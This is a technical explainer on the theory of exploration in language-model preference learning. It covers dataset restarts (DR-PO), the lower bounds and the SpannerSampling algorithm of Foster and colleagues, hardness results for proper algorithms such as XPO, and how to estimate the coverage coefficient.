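Restarts don't create coverage by themselves. The theory assumes that the stored responses come from π₀. When π₀ continues one of its own responses from a random point, the complete text has the same distribution as a fresh sample. The first batch therefore finds good responses no more often than ordinary sampling would. Later, the restarts keep the learner training on texts that π₀ reaches, even if the learner's own policy no longer reaches them.

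Restarts help more when the stored texts are better than the model's own. Suppose a good answer requires ten correct choices, and the model makes each with probability 1/2. Starting from the prompt, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If it restarts from a random point in a correct answer that someone else wrote, it succeeds about once in ten attempts.

In the experiments, GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's outputs to those of PPO and DPO on average, both on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, where Chang and colleagues trained models of three sizes. The summarisation models also did better on news articles without further training, which suggests that the restarts did not cause overfitting. DR-PO used no more computation or memory than PPO. This is early evidence, since it comes from a single paper with one automated judge and baselines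 from 2024 or earlier.

### Could restarts extend demonstration-regularised RL?

Chang and colleagues mention in passing that they expect dataset resets could extend *Demonstration-Regularized RL* beyond finite and linear models, but they do not prove it. A standard argument supports this when the reward is known.

Let the learner start from the cloned policy and restart episodes from demonstrated states. In each round, it estimates the Q-function of its current policy by regression, and multiplies each action's probability by exp(α Q̂(s, a)) before normalising. With K for KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC), the average gap to the expert's return over T rounds is at most

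K/(αT) + αH³/8,

plus the regression error. The best α makes this √(KH³/(2T)). For K = 0.02 and H = 5, a gap of 0.1 takes 125 rounds, each with its own regression.

The demonstrations improve the clone, which lowers K, the quantity the cloning theorem bounds. They also supply the states where the argument needs accurate Q-values. For the regression, the learner can try both the expert's recorded action and its own from each of these states. The function class must contain the Q-function of every policy that arises, but it need not be closed under backups of optimistic values. The argument also requires no bonuses.

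This sketch guarantees a return only about as high as the expert's, as does the original pipeline. Extending the sketch to a fitted reward would require including the KL penalty in the objective, because the analysis of reward fitting relies on the penalty to keep the planner near its data. The argument also requires a system that can return to earlier states, such as a language model or a simulator.

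### A lower bound on running time

A learner that explores well enough to need few labels still has to generate good responses. Foster and colleagues prove that the time this takes depends on the reference policy's coverage.

The analysis counts the samples the learner draws from the model. The weak oracle lets the learner sample only from π₀, while the strong oracle also lets it sample from any policy proportional to π₀(y) exp(θᵀφ(y)/λ), where φ(y) is a vector of d features. Scores for complete responses are therefore linear in these features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a reward model. The learner sees a response's features only after drawing it.

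For rewards between 0 and 1, any algorithm that works for all such problems with coverage coefficient at most C_cov must either label at least an eighth of all possible responses or make on the order of

min( exp(λ²d/2), exp(1/(2λ)), C_cov )

draws. This holds even for a single prompt and with the strong oracle.

The proof uses a problem with one good response, which π₀ rarely produces. A policy with parameter θ also rarely produces it unless θ points almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can either search over directions, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or sample from π₀ until the response appears.

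The first term makes the theorem's bound weak for models with few features. With d = 4,096, the bound is largest at λ = 1/16, where both exponentials equal e⁸, or about 3,000 draws. At λ = 0.01 the first term is only 1.2, so the bound is trivial, although the problem may still be hard for other reasons, such as those in the 3-SAT example.

The lower bound also applies only to algorithms that use the model as a sampler. A developer can usually compute features for any text, including an answer that a person wrote, so a demonstration can supply the hidden response without any search.

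### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses only the weak oracle. Its running time is polynomial in C_cov, but the number of labels it uses doesn't depend on C_cov.

The learner first collects a small set of informative response pairs, called a spanner. For each prompt, it draws many pairs from π₀ without requesting reward labels. Let u be the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair, and let Σ summarise the pairs collected so far. The learner requests labels for a pair and adds it to the spanner only when √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) exceeds a threshold ν. As with other linear models, only a limited number of pairs can exceed this threshold, so drawing more pairs makes the spanner more complete without increasing the limit on labels.

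Then, in each exploration round, the learner fits a linear reward to all labelled pairs by least squares and draws a comparison response y′ from π₀. It rewards every other response y with its estimated advantage over y′, or with zero if the spanner doesn't cover the pair well. It then samples a response from the Gibbs policy of these truncated rewards and requests rewards for it and y′.

The truncation limits how many samples the learner must draw. An estimate for a poorly covered response can be much too high, and the Gibbs policy would then favour a response that π₀ almost never produces. The threshold ν ensures that the remaining estimates are wrong by at most λ, which changes exp(r/λ) by a factor of at most e. The learner can therefore sample from the truncated policy by rejection, using on the order of C_cov draws from π₀ per response.

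For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs

d²/(λ · min(ε, λ)) labels and C_cov/λ² times the square of that number in draws.

For d = 25 and λ = ε = 0.1, this is 62,500 labels. With C_cov = 10, it also requires about 4 trillion draws, so the result is polynomial but not practical. Sampling a response from the finished policy still takes on the order of C_cov draws from π₀, and the printed constants raise this to tens of thousands even when C_cov is 10.

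Apart from sampling, each round requires only least squares and matrix operations. For linear rewards, the algorithm is therefore efficient whenever the reference policy has good coverage. Foster and colleagues expect it to extend fairly easily to classes with a small eluder dimension, but they don't know how to handle realistic classes such as transformers. Building a spanner for such a class would require another way to recognise an informative pair.

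### Limits of changing the training loss

Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if every response it submits for labelling is a sample from a policy in its class. They prove, assuming the randomised exponential time hypothesis introduced in the section on hardness, that no proper algorithm can match SpannerSampling's guarantee for linear scores, even if its running time is allowed to grow polynomially in exp(1/λ). XPO and other methods that explore through the training loss are proper, so the result applies to them.

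The proof uses the problem of assigning true or false to variables to satisfy as many clauses as possible, where a clause is satisfied only if all its conditions are. Each response represents a clause, and the policy's parameters represent an assignment. Unless the assignment satisfies many clauses, the policy almost always gives an empty response with no information about the reward, so the learner would have to solve the clause problem before it could explore.

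SpannerSampling avoids this because it is allowed to discard a sample before requesting a label. It can draw thousands of responses from π₀ and submit only those with unfamiliar features for labelling. A proper algorithm can also sample from π₀, but it has to submit every response it draws, so a long search uses many labels.

If the hypothesis is true, no efficient procedure can carry out XPO's steps for every linear problem, even with better optimisation of the loss. The theorem doesn't rule out XPO working well on ordinary prompts, or a richer policy class representing the truncated policy directly. Foster and colleagues leave open which other policy classes would make exploration through training easier.

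### Exploring token by token

The coverage coefficient for whole responses can grow exponentially with their length. If the optimal policy makes the right token twice as likely as π₀ does at each of 100 positions, the probability ratio for the full response is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

A multi-step version of SpannerSampling depends on the largest ratio for a single token instead. It works backwards from the last position. At each position, it keeps a small set of informative prefixes, restarts generation from them, and fits the scores for the next token. It needs polynomially many labels and draws, but the exponents are much larger than SpannerSampling's. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. The bounds don't depend on the size of the vocabulary, so an action can also be a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof.

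This improvement requires the scores behind the optimal next-token probabilities to be linear in the known features. A reward that is linear in features of the whole response doesn't guarantee this, because the log-partition value of the possible continuations is generally not linear.

The 3-SAT example shows how much the theorem depends on this assumption. With a uniform reference policy over binary tokens, no token's ratio exceeds 2, so token-level coverage is excellent. But the optimal score for the first token depends on whether a satisfying assignment starts with it. If a short list of known features could express these scores linearly, the algorithm would solve 3-SAT efficiently. The hardness result of Kane and colleagues concerns models whose unregularised values are linear, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

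### Measuring coverage

When a checker marks answers right or wrong, a developer can estimate coverage from the share p of correct answers that π₀ gives to a prompt. With reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the coverage coefficient for that prompt is

1/( p + (1 − p) exp(−1/λ) ).

At λ = 0.1, this is about 100 for p = 0.01 and about 22,000 for p = 0.000001.

Foster and colleagues cite several 2024 studies of inference-time computation as evidence that existing models have good coverage on tasks of interest. One of them, *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown and colleagues, studies repeated sampling, in which researchers draw many answers to the same problem and check whether any is correct.

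An average success rate can hide poor coverage. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a success rate of 50 per cent, but its coverage of the rest may be as bad as the KL weight permits. Since C_cov is a maximum over prompts, a developer would have to check each problem separately. Measuring a low success rate also takes many attempts. If 1,000 attempts at a problem all fail, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that p is below 0.003, which puts the coefficient at λ = 0.1 between about 330 and 22,000.

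Chat usually has no checker, so the coverage estimate has to rely on a fitted reward. A response that is rare under π₀ but has a high score may be a good answer or a reward model error, and the estimate does not distinguish between the two.
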